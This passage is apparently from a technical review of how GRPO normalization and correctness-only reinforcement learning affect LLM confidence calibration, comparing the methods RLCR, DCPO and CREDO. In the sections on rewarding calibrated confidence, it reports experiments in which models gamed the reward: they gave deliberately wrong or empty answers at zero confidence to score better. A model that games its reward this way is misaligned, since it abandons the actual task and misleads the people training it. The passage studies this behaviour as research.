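Without σ₁ and σ₀, this would be the true advantage. When most forecasts are above one half, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, because the logarithm changes faster near 0 than near 1. Dividing by σ₀ and σ₁ therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the reward for it.

The formula becomes simpler when the forecasts lie close together around a value m. The spreads σ₁ and σ₀ are then proportional to 1/m and 1/(1 − m), so GRPO's update is the one that a mean-only method would make if the true probability were

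p · m / [p · m + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

For a true probability of 0.7, this gives:

| Forecasts lie close to | Probability that the update aims for |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 |

Normalization pushes a model that already forecasts 0.7 towards 0.84, and the target moves further away as the forecasts rise. The forecasts stop rising only at the highest available value. If the true probability is below one half, they fall to the lowest available value.

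Bereket and Leskovec checked this feedback loop in a simulation with a true probability of 0.7 and groups of 1,000 forecasts. When forecasts were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, GRPO's advantages were nearly correct. When forecasts were concentrated around the truth, GRPO gave overconfident forecasts advantages that were too high, and the error was larger when most forecasts were close to 1. They found the same pattern in simulated advantages based on squared error, but did not train a model with that reward.

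### Events with more than two outcomes

With three or more possible outcomes, the division can distort a forecast in other ways. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that, in very large groups, GRPO's update aims for probabilities proportional to

q(k) / σ(k)

Here q(k) is the probability of outcome k given the evidence the model has found, and σ(k) is the spread of the forecasts' rewards if k occurs. The formula leaves out the small constant in the denominator. The target is correct only if all the spreads are equal.

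Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their spreads are proportional to these probabilities, the target is one third for each outcome, so training flattens the forecast. If the spreads are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, the target becomes about 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15, so the second outcome looks most likely instead of the first. Training always sharpens the forecast if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads.

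Ye and colleagues tested the division by training GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched a dated news archive before each forecast. The researchers compared runs with and without the division under two rewards, one logarithmic and one based on squared error. Under both rewards, forecasts got progressively worse with the division, although the model picked the right outcome about as often as without it.

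Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. The possible flattening and shifting therefore remain theoretical here. The proof also assumes that every forecast in a group uses the same evidence, but in training each attempt ran its own searches. Still, the runs differed only in the division, so they isolate its effect on a large model's forecasts.

### The probability a model assigns to its own answer

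Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers without requiring the model to estimate how likely it is to be right. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how Qwen3-8B's confidence changed during GRPO training on mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and varied less from answer to answer.

The formula for this confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. Even at 0.99 per token, the product over 500 tokens would be below 0.01, so the reported values are probably some kind of per-token average. Like the confidence measure in LENS, such an average depends on the wording as well as the answer.

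Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. Accuracy across five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But a measure that Ma and colleagues restricted to confidence ranges where the model is overconfident rose from 0.312 to 0.362. When they asked the model to state its confidence instead, both measures improved, but the stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.61 to 0.53.

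They blame the correctness-only objective. They claim to prove that, without a term encouraging variety, the best solution must put all its probability on a single correct response. The claim is too strong, because a model that divides its probability between two correct responses also earns the full reward. But correctness-only training tends to narrow the range of answers, as the falls in pass@256 suggest. Their argument doesn't depend on a group mean or standard deviation.

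Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, examined only the token that gives the final choice, such as "B" or "unsafe". They sampled 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, this token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the choice was right.

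To find out why, they replaced a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice. The model switched to the new choice at least 92% of the time and again gave it a probability close to 1. The final token therefore mostly copies the conclusion of the preceding text, and its probability measures how clearly that text points to a choice.

GRPO training left the models' confidence close to 1. For the smallest model, accuracy on a commonsense test rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.299 to 0.244, mainly because the model was wrong less often. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO had no well-calibrated responses to reinforce. But a reward based only on correctness would not have favoured such responses anyway, since a correct answer receives a reward of 1 at any level of confidence.

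### Overconfidence without the division

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Yaldiz and colleagues compare GRPO with and without the division, so their results don't show that the division causes overconfidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* because they trained without the division. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for correctness on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then asked it to state its confidence in each answer.

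The trained model nearly always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1, although only 63% of its answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other datasets, training barely changed average accuracy, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. These runs subtracted the group mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, so the division isn't necessary for this kind of overconfidence, though subtracting the mean may contribute to it.

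The untrained model was already overconfident, and the rise in ECE on other datasets didn't appear in every model. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment, ECE on those datasets stayed at 0.48 for an OLMo model and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B, so correctness-only training mostly left existing overconfidence in place.

A model can also have information about whether its answers are right that its stated confidence leaves out. In the HotpotQA experiment, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, although its ECE was almost as bad. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for a GRPO model answering mathematics problems. The confidence number it wrote had an AUROC of 0.78, while an average over all the digits it might have written had an AUROC of 0.86.

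### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Dropping the division by the standard deviation corrected the forecasts in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments without reducing accuracy, but only because the reward was already a proper scoring rule, meaning that it is highest on average when the stated probability equals the true one. The logarithmic reward is one example. Another uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which trainers subtract from the reward.

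Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward for correctness, in a method they call RLCR. The model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 but only −0.01 at 0.1. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best confidence is q = p, and the average reward is then p². This increases with p, so the model cannot gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right.

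The logarithmic score doesn't offer the same protection. With equal weight on correctness and the logarithmic score, an honest answer earns on average

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is negative whenever p is below about 65%, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues produced this behaviour in an artificial task of predicting a random draw from five options. With the logarithmic score, the model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time and got none right, whereas with the Brier score it got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version did not collapse and scored 59.5%.

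RLCR reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 under correctness-only training to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy. Calibration was worse on unfamiliar data, with an ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets.

Most of the improvement comes from the reward, and part comes from asking the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Asking the model trained only on correctness for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without the analysis still reached 0.09.

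RLCR can weaken the training signal on hard problems. If the model states a well-calibrated confidence of p, a correct answer earns only 2p more than a wrong one. At a pass rate of 5%, that difference is 0.1 instead of the usual 1, so a method that only subtracts the group mean gets a tenth of the usual signal from a rare success. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore the signal, but it could also distort the model's stated confidence again.

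Ma and colleagues' tests of RLCR are consistent with this concern. Compared with a GRPO model that also stated its confidence, RLCR scored higher on MATH-500 and two AMC tests but lower on the harder AIME tests (32.8% versus 40.0% in 2024, and 24.1% versus 28.3% in 2025). However, each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the weaker signal would explain the lower scores only if training did not use the division.

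### Separating confidence from reasoning

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is correct, training it to give correct responses more often also raises its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. This doesn't contradict Damani and colleagues' result about the best possible solution, because the two goals can conflict during training even if a single model could satisfy both.

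The DCPO method gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards and advantages. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence tokens. The target for the stated confidence is a weighted average of the answer's own correctness and the share of answers in the whole group that are correct.

However, DCPO measures the error as an absolute difference, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight, and the model is right 70% of the time but cannot tell which answers are right. In a large group, the target is 0.85 for each correct answer and 0.35 for each wrong one. The average absolute error is smallest at the more common target, so the model does best by always stating a confidence of 0.85, even though its accuracy is 0.70. DCPO also divides its confidence rewards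 by their standard deviation, and Ma and colleagues didn't test DCPO without that step.

Fan and colleagues later compared the same methods, also on Qwen3-8B, and averaged the results over three training runs:

| Method | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | ECE, Ma and colleagues | Accuracy, Fan and colleagues | ECE, Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 70.6% | 0.199 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 68.2% | 0.159 |
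| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 72.2% | 0.217 |

The two groups used partly different mathematics tests, so their absolute scores aren't comparable. Both found that DCPO was the most accurate of the three, but Fan and colleagues found that it was no better calibrated than GRPO. In both studies, RLCR improved calibration but slightly reduced accuracy. Separating the rewards seems to protect accuracy, but whether it improves calibration is less certain.

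Damani and colleagues tried another kind of separation, in which they took a model already trained for correctness and applied a Brier reward only to its confidence and the analysis before it. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for RLCR. When they applied the same calibration reward to the whole response, with no reward for correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect (an ECE of zero) but its accuracy was zero.

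Stated confidence also tends to cluster on a few values, which Fan and colleagues found in the untrained model as well as after GRPO, RLCR and DCPO. Their method, CREDO, reads the probabilities of two reserved tokens at the end of a response and takes the first token's share of the total as the model's confidence. Training can then adjust this number directly, without the model first having to generate a better one. When they trained on programming and tested on mathematics, CREDO had an ECE of 0.117, compared with 0.170 for RLCR and 0.335 for GRPO. CREDO still uses the division for the text of the answer and analysis, but not for the confidence value.

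### Confidence on impossible problems

If no answer can pass the verifier, the right confidence is zero. Training on correctness alone provides no signal for this, with or without dividing by the group's standard deviation, but calibration rewards do. For example, if four wrong answers have a stated confidence of 0.9 and four have 0.1, RLCR gives them rewards of −0.81 and −0.01. After subtracting the mean, the low-confidence answers have advantages of +0.40 and the high-confidence ones −0.40.

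This works only if the stated confidences differ, so calibration training may be harder to start after correctness-only training has pushed nearly all of them above 0.9. RLCR also reinforces everything in a cautious answer, including its faulty reasoning. DCPO limits this effect to the confidence tokens. However, its division can turn the difference between stated confidences of 2% and 3% into a full-sized training signal, as it does with small length penalties.

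The division can also cause overconfidence when a model cannot tell impossible problems from solved ones. Suppose it always succeeds on 70% of a set of similar-looking problems and always fails on the other 30%. It should then state a confidence of 0.7 on all of them. The answers in each group are all correct or all wrong, so only the stated confidences produce differences in reward. This is like forecasting an event with a probability of 0.7, and the division would push the model towards certainty even on the impossible problems. Damani and colleagues avoid this by leaving the division out, although nobody appears to have tested RLCR with and without it on such a mixture.

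Even without the division, a confidence of 0.7 is far too high for the impossible problems, however low the ECE of the whole set is. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions in their training data, which could help a model recognize such problems. But their main HotpotQA test used questions with both paragraphs present, so its low ECE is little evidence of good calibration on questions that lack the necessary information.

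Some remedies leave the model unable to express near-zero confidence. Yaldiz and colleagues train the final token towards equal probabilities for all the options when the model's choice is wrong. This lowered ECE in all 12 of their comparisons with GRPO, usually with little change in accuracy. But the lowest confidence the method aims for is one divided by the number of options, so on a question with four options, all of them wrong, the model would still give its choice a 25% chance of being right.
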